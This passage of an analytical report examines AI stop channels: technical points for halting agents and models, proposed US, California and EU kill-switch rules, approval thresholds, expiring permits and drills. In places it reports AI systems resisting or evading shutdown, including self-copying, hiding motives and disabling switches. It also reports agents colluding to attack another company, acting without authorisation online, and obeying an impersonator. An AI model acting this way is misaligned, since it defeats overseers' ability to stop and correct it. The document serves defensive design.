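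An investigator who found these weaknesses after a breach would very likely have blamed them for it. This organisation had them without any known breach, which supports the concern about hindsight. The Coast Guard had seen similar problems in comparable inspections, so the organisation was probably not unusual.

The inspection detected no breach, but it could not rule one out, because the organisation did not send its workstations' logs to its central monitoring system or keep its records long enough for a thorough search of past activity. The team therefore could not look for every technique it had planned to check, including some uses of valid accounts. An intruder who used one of the shared passwords might have left nothing for the team to find.

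The inspection also covered only one organisation, which had asked for it. Organisations that volunteer may be more careful than average, or they may already suspect a problem. This one was an infrastructure operator, not a supplier with a console for controlling other companies' systems, and such suppliers may protect their administrators better than operators protect their office workstations.

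Comparing breached suppliers with unbreached ones would give a much better answer. Researchers could match each breached supplier with several others of similar size that sell similar products, then have assessors check all of them against the same list of measures. To remove most of the effect of hindsight, the assessors would work from records made before the breach and would not know which companies attackers had entered. Insurers and outside auditors may already hold suitable records, because they examine many companies before anything goes wrong.

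## What is an AI stop channel, and who has proposed one?

An AI stop channel consists of the people, credentials, network paths and mechanisms that can halt a running AI system from outside it. If an AI company can halt a model that thousands of customers use, its stop channel is part of a vendor management plane. The channel can go wrong through a failed stop, in which an authorized person orders a halt but the system keeps running, or a false stop, in which the system halts without an authorized order, perhaps because an intruder sent the command.

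US lawmakers and the state of California have proposed making large AI companies maintain an AI stop channel. Their proposals mainly cover who could order a stop and when, with little on keeping intruders out.

### Five places to stop a running system

Suppose the hypothetical supplier uses an AI agent for routine maintenance of its 40,000 devices. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through other software. This agent has its own account on the management console, and an AI company runs its model on servers rented from a cloud provider. One night the agent misreads a request and starts wiping 100 devices a second.

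The supplier's administrators can disable the agent's account. If the console checks the account before every command, the wiping stops within seconds, but if it accepts any unexpired session token, the agent keeps its access until the token expires. Microsoft's access tokens, for example, last 60 to 90 minutes by default, far longer than a full wipe takes. Even with instant checks, an administrator who takes two minutes to react is too late to save 12,000 devices. Disabling the account also doesn't cancel queued commands or block a second account that the agent has created.

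The AI company can refuse requests from the supplier, or stop the model from answering anyone. The supplier can cut off its own agent by deleting the API key the agent uses to reach the model. Without the model's replies, the agent can't choose new actions, so this usually works within seconds. But a script the model has already written can still run to the end, and some agents switch to another company's model when their usual one doesn't respond.

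Engineers can also end the jobs that run the agent and its model. The supplier controls the scheduler that runs the agent's program, and the AI company controls the one that runs the model. Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, gives a program 30 seconds by default to finish its work before killing it. Schedulers restart programs that seem to have crashed, so a program may come back if an engineer kills it but leaves its job in place. A job that the agent has scheduled on another system will also survive, much as one did at JumpCloud.

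Whoever runs the network can block the agent from reaching the console, or the model's servers from reaching the internet. A new firewall rule takes effect quickly, though some firewalls leave existing connections open. The system keeps running behind the block and can still affect anything on its own side. A block that covers too much can also lock out the engineers, as Facebook's 2021 outage did.

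The cloud provider can power off the servers through their BMCs, which have serious weaknesses, or cut the electricity. A single server stops almost at once, but a popular model runs on many servers, often in several data centres, so the provider needs an accurate list of them. Cutting the power erases the servers' working memory, which investigators may need, and stops any other customers' work on the same machines.

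| Where to stop it | Who holds the power | How fast it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's credentials | The company whose systems the agent uses | Seconds, or until the token expires | Queued commands and other accounts |
| Access to the model | The AI company; the customer, for its own agents | Usually seconds | Scripts already running and backup models |
| Jobs at the scheduler | Whoever runs the servers' software | About half a minute | Jobs on other systems and automatic restarts |
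| Network links | Whoever runs the network | Seconds to minutes | Work behind the block and, sometimes, open connections |
| Server power | The data centre's operator | Seconds for one server, longer for a fleet | Servers missing from the operator's list |

None of these stops can cancel an instruction that another system has already received. For example, a laptop that has accepted a wipe command will erase itself even if the agent is then stopped.

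They also don't reach copies of the model on other people's servers. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. Thieves could do the same with stolen weights. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that advanced models can resist a shutdown by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and reports that researchers have caught models trying all three. A model would have difficulty keeping a copy of itself running, though, because a large model needs expensive servers, and their owner can turn them off after noticing the copy.

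### Existing tools

Companies can carry out most of these stops with ordinary administrative tools, and security products add some faster ones. For example, CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which runs on customers' computers, has a function called network containment. An administrator selects a computer in the Falcon console, and the software blocks all of that computer's connections except those to CrowdStrike's cloud and to any addresses the customer has exempted.

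CrowdStrike designed containment for infected computers, but it would also isolate a computer running an agent. Containment leaves the agent's program running and its tokens valid, and it can't affect a model on somebody else's servers.

Falcon's console is also a vendor management plane, so an intruder who controlled it could isolate healthy computers. Such a system can cause widespread damage even by accident. In July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

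### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The description below follows the text on Lieu's website, which dates from ten days before the bill was introduced.

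The bill covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market cloud prices, and the company offers it to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Read literally, this may leave out a powerful model that a company uses only internally, though the Department of Homeland Security could change the definitions every year.

Companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When the department writes the detailed rules, it must also consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It must also consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

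The department, acting through CISA, could order a stop after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Other kinds can occur before any damage, such as when a system hides its actions from a monitoring mechanism or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.

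A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with the minimum $500 million of revenue would owe that much after 25 days.

The bill doesn't require companies to secure the stop channel. It doesn't limit how many employees may use the channel, require a second person's approval, or require the channel to be separate from the company's other systems. It also doesn't specify how a company should check that an order comes from the government. Someone with a convincing forged order could therefore cause a false stop without breaking into any system.

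The bill treats sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction as a covered incident, so a company would have to report an intruder who blocked a stop. A false stop doesn't clearly fit any of the definitions. The bill also makes an exception for technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so a company that learned during an emergency that its stop didn't work might escape a penalty by repairing it in that time.

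Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. These standards could cover security.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wants any company that sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. Under his AI Emergency Button Act, the companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

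The bill can still proceed, since Paul's objection stopped only the shortcut. But a day earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that neither this bill nor two other AI bills had a timetable for a vote. Kennedy's reported remarks cover the need for a switch and who should hold it, but not how companies should protect it.

### California

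California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required large AI developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that he revived the idea two years later. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on several possible changes to the law, including a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation regularly verifying its "efficacy". The order did not itself require any company to build a switch.

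An auditor can test whether a stop channel works by ordering a stop and checking that the system halts. That test would not necessarily find a weakness that lets an intruder order a stop. The auditor would have to look for that separately, for example by trying to stop a test model with an ordinary employee's account.

The agency's advice goes further than the order. The agency recommends that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the state would use this power when a company refused to act.

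California officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. An order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could therefore act before an incident, while the House bill requires a finding that one has already happened.

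Verification depends on how independent the auditors are. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The agency suggests that the state, rather than the companies, could assign auditors their work.

The recommendations have no force without legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December.

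On 19 November, three members of Congress published an outline of another federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would give the government emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that officials can't tell from this phrase, or from California's "emergency", what evidence they need. The House bill's figures for deaths and damage are clearer, but waiting for ten deaths would defeat much of the purpose, so officials would probably have to rely on that bill's vaguer definitions too.

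### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose duties take effect in stages, includes a stop requirement for "high-risk" systems. These are mostly systems for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or helping to run critical infrastructure, regardless of how much computing power went into them. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The safe state matters for equipment such as a water pump, which could do harm if it simply froze.

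Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It does not mention the stop button, but halting a system without permission alters its performance, so the article probably covers some false stops. It is less clear whether Article 15 covers an attacker who uses an administrator's stolen session and exploits no flaw in the AI system.

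| Proposal or law | Status | Who would carry out the stop | Security of the stop channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 | The company, on its own decision or a federal order | No requirement; voluntary standards could cover it |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked from fast passage on 16 September 2026 | The company | Not part of Kennedy's reported case for the bill |
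| California's executive order | Signed on 18 September 2026; asked only for advice | Left open | Independent checks that the switch works |
| California's recommendations | Published in November 2026; not law | The company, on its own decision or a state order | Verified shutdown procedures |
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024, with duties arriving in stages | The people overseeing the system | General protection against outsiders who exploit weaknesses |

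### Do kill switches create a new weakness?

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, published the best-known argument against built-in kill switches in August 2025. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that a permanent control outside the owner's reach is a vulnerability, and that attackers will eventually find it whatever its makers intended. His main precedent was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip, promoted by the US government, that gave investigators built-in access. Reber did not object to optional software that the owner controls, such as a function for wiping a lost phone. Nvidia had a commercial interest, since foreign customers might avoid chips that the US government could turn off.

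Reber argued against switches inside chips, which none of the American proposals described here would require. Under the House bill, the company would carry out the order with its own tools. The government would not get access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. An AI company that runs its own model can already stop it, so a law would mostly require the company to keep that ability working.

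Part of Reber's argument still applies. A company that has to obey an order quickly may replace several slow, separate controls with one command that stops everything. That would make failed stops less likely, but an attacker who stole access to it could cause a much larger false stop. Attackers have already misused bulk commands at Viasat and Mobile Guardian.

Other critics doubt that a complete shutdown is possible. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and that critics complained of its "technically infeasible requirements". The objection is strong for a model whose weights are public, because its developer can't stop other people's copies, but much weaker for a model that runs only on servers the company controls. The House bill avoids some of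 the difficulty by applying to companies that offer the model as a service.

### What happens to the people who rely on the model

A stop that works can also do harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a government order could interrupt businesses that depend on a model. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. If a hospital uses a model to analyse prescriptions, it would lose that model if a rogue agent at another company led to the model being halted everywhere.

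Supporters answer that companies can deploy AI more widely if they know they can stop it. One supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu compares the bill to a "braking system" and predicts that developers with good shutdown controls will win customers in riskier markets. That prediction doesn't address how a customer such as a hospital would cope when its software stops.

Graduated measures are better. If the AI company suspends only the rogue agent's account, the hospital notices nothing. If the fault is in the model, the company may be able to move customers to an earlier version. This works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault, the company keeps enough servers ready for it, and the command that stops the new version leaves the old one running.

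The disagreement depends partly on how often emergencies and false stops would happen. Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of an emergency in which a stop could prevent $10 billion of harm, and the stop works four times out of five. The channel is then worth $80 million a year. If each false stop costs customers $400 million, the channel does more good than harm if false stops happen less than once in five years. If hospitals and banks come to depend on the model and a false stop costs $4 billion, the limit becomes once in 50 years. These figures are assumptions, but they illustrate why the security of the channel matters more as more people rely on the model.

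## What would these measures require of an AI stop channel?

An AI stop channel has to stop a model whenever the company needs it to, and never otherwise. Most precautions against a failed stop make a false stop more likely, and vice versa. If any of 50 engineers can stop a model alone, the company can almost always find somebody to do it, but an intruder who takes over any one of their computers can cause a false stop. Requiring five approvals makes a false stop very difficult, but it also makes it very difficult to stop the model at three in the morning when the company needs to.

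The same conflict arises with much simpler machines. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous technology, describes how Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

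One attack can also threaten both requirements. In 2017, investigators found the Triton malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant after it accidentally shut the plant down. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency, which could have made an emergency stop fail.

Perez examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies. None fully sets out how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may run again. Most of the requirements below are therefore inferences from the takeovers and outages already described, though Perez and other writers have proposed some of them.

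### A system that may interfere with its own stop

An ordinary management plane has to keep out intruders, but the routers and laptops under it don't try to avoid its commands. An AI agent might, either because somebody has given it malicious instructions or because a stop would prevent it from finishing its task.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during an internal security test in which they should have worked separately, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Perez reports that Hugging Face cut off the attackers before it knew who they were, and that OpenAI realised only four days later that the agents were its own.

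OpenAI was running these agents with reduced safeguards, and neither account describes them disobeying an order to stop. But the delay shows that, with any stop channel, a company can't order a stop until it knows that its own system is responsible.

Experiments have shown that models can resist shutdown, but have not shown that they do so often. Perez reports a resistance rate of about 16% in one test built from realistic, harmless scenarios. That is far below the rates in scenarios researchers designed to put models under pressure.

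An agent's model only produces output, and conventional software turns that output into actions. Perez concludes that people can halt this software by conventional means, such as revoking a credential, whatever the model produces. A company can still tell the model to stop, but its stop channel shouldn't depend on the model complying.

Agents can also be too obedient. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and transferred its administrative rights. A mechanism outside the agent therefore has to check who sent a stop command.

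### What each measure requires

| Measure | Requirement for the stop channel | Failure it mainly prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-band management network | A network path and login system that don't depend on the AI's own servers | Failed stop | Inference from the Facebook and Rogers outages |
| Separation of management from the service | Stop credentials and logs that no AI agent can use or alter | Both | Perez proposes independent controls and protected records |
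| Privileged access workstation (PAW) | Computers for ordering stops that run no AI agents | Both | Inference from the clean source principle |
| Just-in-time rights | An exception: a permanent right to stop the system and do nothing else | Failed stop | Inference from the speed of a mass wipe |
| Zero trust | Signed orders, checked where they take effect | False stop | Perez proposes authentication; the place of the check is an inference |
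| Partitions | A separate stop for each group of servers | Large false stops | Inference from the Viasat and Kaseya attacks |

Suppose an AI company runs a model on ten clusters, which are groups of servers that share a scheduler and a network. If the stop command travels over the same network as customers' requests, a flood of requests can delay it. If engineers log in through a service that runs on those clusters, a fault there can lock them out. The company therefore needs a separate network path to each cluster and a small login system that runs outside the clusters, to avoid Facebook's circular dependencies.

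An AI company may also have a dependency that Facebook did not. If it uses its own model to sort alarms, write repair scripts or operate servers, those tools stop when the model does. Staff must be able to order and confirm a stop without them. Perez similarly proposes that a supervising authority in government plan to work without any AI system it may order stopped.

Keeping credentials away from agents is hard because companies give agents administrative work. An agent that maintains servers may be able to read a script containing a stop credential, much as Verkada's attackers found administrator logins on a support server. The agent could then trigger a false stop. If it could edit the list of people allowed to order a stop, it could also make a legitimate stop fail. The company has to look for such paths and close them before it gives the agent access.

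Logs need the same protection. Perez recommends keeping essential records out of an agent's reach, because records it can alter remain unreliable even after someone stops it. The company should also protect its list of running servers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes finding the hardware a rogue system is running on as one of the tools for an emergency shutdown. If an agent can start new servers and leave them off the list, a stop that reaches every listed server will still miss the new ones.

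The people who order stops need computers without AI agents. Some agents can open files and type commands on an engineer's machine. On a computer used to order stops, such an agent might see an order before it goes out or send one itself. Under the clean source principle, the service that configures these computers must also be out of the agents' reach.

Just-in-time rights are poorly suited to stopping an AI in an emergency. If an agent is wiping 100 devices a second, it wipes another 6,000 for every minute an officer spends requesting a temporary right. The officers who order stops should therefore have a permanent right to halt the model. To limit the danger, the company can make this right very narrow, so that an officer can't use it to restart the model, change it or read customers' data. Someone who stole the right could still cause a false stop, so the channel also needs approvals.

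Each officer would sign orders with a secret key kept in a small hardware device. An order would name the cluster and the action, and include a number that had never been used before. A simple program at the cluster would check the signature and the number before halting anything. An intruder on the management network could still block an order, but could not forge one or resend an old one. A number is safer than a time stamp because a cluster with a wrong clock might reject a genuine order as out of date.

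Partitions have to match the stops a company may need to make. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The withdrawal affected far more people than the order covered, though it was not a false stop, because the government had ordered the restriction.

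Partitioning also creates more places where a stop can fail. If a stop order has an independent 99% chance of working at each of ten clusters, the chance that all ten halt is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%. A company that divides its servers to limit false stops therefore has to check each cluster afterwards and needs another way to stop any that are still running, such as cutting their power.

### How many people should approve a stop?

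Suppose the AI company has five officers who can approve a stop. Each is reachable in time with probability 0.9, and intruders control each officer's key or computer with probability 0.02 in a given year, all independently. If a stop needs *k* approvals and each of the *n* officers is available with probability *p*, the chance of getting enough approvals is

the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>,

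where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* officers from *n*. The same formula with *p* = 0.02 gives the chance that intruders control enough officers to force a false stop.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough officers respond | Chance that intruders can force a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.99999 | 0.096 |
| Two | 0.9995 | 0.0038 |
| Three | 0.991 | 0.00008 |

Requiring a second approval reduces the risk of a false stop from about one in ten to one in 260, while genuine stops fail for lack of approvals about once in 2,200 attempts. Requiring a third reduces the risk of a false stop to about one in 13,000, but roughly one genuine stop in 117 then fails.

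The best number of approvals depends on what each failure costs. As before, this example assumes a 1% chance each year of an emergency in which a stop would prevent $10 billion of harm, and a cost of $400 million for each false stop. If intruders always use the power they gain, the two failures together cost an average of about $38 million a year with one approval, $1.6 million with two and $0.9 million with three. If the chance of an emergency is 10% a year, the average is about $2 million with two approvals and $8.6 million with three. Requiring only one approval to stop the whole model is a poor choice in both cases, but the choice between two and three depends on guesses about how often emergencies happen.

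The chance of getting enough approvals also depends on how quickly the officers must answer. An officer who would almost certainly answer within an hour may have only an even chance of answering within a minute. With *p* at 0.5, the chance of getting one approval is 97%, but it falls to 81% for two and 50% for three. A company that may need to stop a system within a minute should therefore pay people to be on duty, because phoning officers from a list won't be fast enough.

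A company can also gain time by delaying irreversible actions. Perez proposes that the law require such delays for certain actions, for example by holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted data recoverable, but would exempt actions for which the delay itself is dangerous. If a supplier's devices wait an hour before obeying a wipe command, the supplier's staff have time to get two approvals and cancel it.

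### When the officers share a weakness

The calculation assumes that each officer fails or is compromised independently, which isn't true if all five log in through the same identity provider. An intruder who controls that provider may be able to pose as every officer at once, much as Storm-0558 used one stolen key to get into accounts at 22 organisations.

If intruders have a 1% chance of taking over the identity provider in a given year, the chance of a false stop that year is at least 1%, however many approvals the company requires. That is about 130 times the table's figure for three approvals.

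A shared provider also makes failed stops more likely. If the provider is down 1% of the time, the chance that three approvals succeed falls from 0.991 to 0.982, and the chance that even one succeeds is only 0.99. An attacker who wants a harmful system to keep running could take the provider offline.

Signed orders avoid this weakness if each cluster stores the officers' public keys and checks signatures itself, without an identity provider. The officers may still all use the same brand of hardware key, receive software from one device-management service or depend on one phone network, as Rogers's staff did. The company can give them two brands of key and phones on different networks, and keep at least one officer in another city.

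### A command or an expiring permit

A system can run until it receives an order to halt, or it can run only while it holds a valid permit that somebody has to keep renewing. Perez points out that requiring a permit changes the default from running to stopping. If an attacker cuts the channel to a system that waits for an order, the order never arrives and the system keeps running. Cutting the channel to a system that needs a permit prevents renewal, so the system stops when the permit expires, even if there was no reason to stop it.

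Researchers have proposed permits mainly for AI chips whose owners may not want to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for hardware that enforces rules on its own use, calls an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block a stop signal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such licences as a "pause button" that governments could use even after companies had installed the chips.

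*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for future chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling an essential function nearby. When the chip is turned on, every circuit has an allowance of zero. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use, and they return a licence signed for that number. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance, then deducts one unit for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the function stops.

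The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. But this is only a design, and it wouldn't help with chips already in use.

An AI company could use a software permit in the same way, with a program at each cluster that halts the model when the permit expires. This would be weaker than a circuit inside the chip, because anyone who controlled the server could remove the program. It would still help if an attacker or a fault cut the channel but left the program running.

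| Event | Stop by command | Expiring permit |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody cuts the channel | Failed stop | False stop when the permit expires |
| Intruders steal enough keys | False stop | Failed stop, because they can keep renewing the permit |
| Somebody destroys every copy of the keys | Failed stop | False stop, possibly permanent |
| Too few officers respond | Failed stop | False stop |
| The officers decide to stop the system | It halts within seconds | It halts when the current permit expires |

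Petrie recommends protecting the licence keys by requiring several independent parties to use them together, keeping backups in different places and using separate keys for different batches of chips. With a licence, unlike a command, requiring more parties makes it harder for a thief to defeat a stop but makes a false stop more likely, because the parties have to come together for every renewal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions an arrangement where a licence from any one of several governments would be enough to keep a chip running. That protects against one government cutting off everyone's chips, but a chip would stop only if all of the governments refused.

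If a permit lasts one day and three of the five officers must approve each renewal, they will fail to renew it on about 0.86% of days, or roughly three times a year. If the permit lasts three days and they renew it daily, it expires only after three failures in a row. The chance of that is 0.0086<sup>3</sup>, less than one in a million for any given three days, provided the failures are independent. They would not be independent if a long network outage caused all three.

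Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore a broken connection, and emergency delivery by satellite or on a storage device carried to the site. A one-day licence could have expired during Rogers's 26-hour outage. But a three-day licence that the officers renew daily always has at least two days left, so refusing to renew it is far too slow to stop a mass wipe.

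The company can combine the two methods, using a command for speed and a permit as a backup. An attacker who blocks the command can keep the system running for three days at most. Forcing a false stop by cutting the channel takes at least two days, which gives staff time to notice and deliver a permit by hand. However, intruders can still cause a false stop by stealing the command keys, and the permit adds another way for the system to halt by mistake.

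A permit also needs a safe way to expire. Engineers design many process plants so that equipment goes to a safe state when it loses power or signal, but a hospital that relies on a model may have no safe state when the model is unavailable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests allowing a basic set of safe actions even without a licence. An AI company could similarly let the model answer questions after its permit expires but block it from using tools.

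### Matching the approvals to the size of the stop

The number of approvals a stop order needs can depend on how much it would stop. One person on duty, or an automatic alarm, could suspend a single agent, because a mistake would affect only one customer. Stopping a cluster might need two approvals, and stopping the whole model three. However, the extra approvals could delay the largest stops, which may also be the most urgent.

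The company could reduce this problem by letting any one officer halt the whole model for ten minutes, after which it resumes unless two colleagues have confirmed the order. If a day-long false stop costs $400 million, a ten-minute one costs about $2.8 million at the same rate. To prevent an intruder from repeating the stop all day, the system could accept only one such order from each officer until a colleague restores the right. Resuming automatically would be dangerous if the emergency were real and the colleagues were unreachable, so the company might keep the agents' access to tools blocked until somebody reviews the stop.

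*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also scales the response to the severity of the incident, from isolating particular systems to shutting down critical infrastructure such as power. It recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly for accidents, like the trading halts on a stock exchange, and stronger measures that officials authorise in advance and escalate step by step if an AI system is deliberately working against human control. Staff on duty may not know at first which of these is happening, so it makes sense to trigger the automatic measures at once and gather approvals for the stronger ones while staff investigate.

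More people should be able to ask for a stop than to order one. According to Perez, after a refinery fire in 2012, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) goes further, proposing that both technical staff and leaders of a possible US government AI project be able to trigger an emergency pause in development.

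### Who can restart the system

Restarting should need more approvals than stopping, because the company can restore the service after a mistaken stop, but a mistaken restart may let the harm continue. Weak restart rules would also make it easy for an attacker to undo a stop. Restarts should therefore require at least three approvals and a different set of keys from the officers' stop keys.

Perez found no law, standard or policy specifying who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. Gruetzemacher argues that containment should stay in place until people have removed the threat, because lifting it earlier would restore the conditions in which the incident began. Before restarting an agent, staff would have to replace its credentials and look for jobs it had scheduled and accounts it had created, as JumpCloud's experience shows the danger of missing any of these.

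Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models in June 2026 is a partial example of an orderly restart. The government had pointed to a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked this method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez notes that no statute required any of these steps.

A strict restart rule makes false stops last longer. If staff can show that an intruder sent the stop order, they shouldn't also need to prove again that the model is safe. But an attacker might claim that a genuine stop was false, so this faster restart still needs all three approvals. The company could then restart one cluster and watch it for an hour before restarting the others.

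### Drills

Only testing can show a company whether its officers are reachable 90% of the time and whether a stop reaches every job. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and is no longer doing anything. The drill should include agents that work as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

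Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes such a drill for an internet provider. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a message to a supplier and an account update that are still in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Staff then check independently that the queued actions have stopped, the credentials no longer work, tasks the agent passed to other processes have ended, and the logs record all of this.

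The independent check matters because the control screen may be wrong. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical officer who suspends a military logistics system and sees a confirmation, while another agent keeps changing shipments through a separate service. These three articles argue for testing but don't include results from the drills they recommend.

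The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had to stop one of its own tests in July 2026. Agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, Eurasia Review reports. It found no resulting harm. The institute was running the test itself, but an AI company may have to stop agents that thousands of customers run on their own servers. An hour would also be far too long to stop a mass wipe.

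A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop channel is reliable. If a company runs 12 monthly drills and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (at the 95% confidence level). Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. No company will stop its whole model 300 times, but companies can test parts of the channel far more often, for example by sending a signed order to a spare server in each cluster every day and phoning an officer at a random hour every week.

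Tests on spare servers can miss faults that affect only live ones. Several times a year, the company could move customers' traffic off one live cluster and then stop that cluster with a real order. As with break-glass access, some drills should take place with the main login service switched off.

The company has to test for false stops separately. Testers could try to halt a cluster with an ordinary employee's account, a copy of an old order or a single officer's key. They could also phone the duty officer with a convincing forgery of a government order and see whether the officer verifies it. The company should also give a test agent the same permissions as its working agents and check that the test agent can't read the stop credentials or alter the logs.

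Customers need drills as well. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when an AI system stops, enough to assess urgent patients, authorise payments or supply water. A hospital could switch off its AI software for an afternoon to test whether staff can still assess urgent patients. If they can, a false stop does less damage, so the AI company can safely require fewer approvals for a stop.
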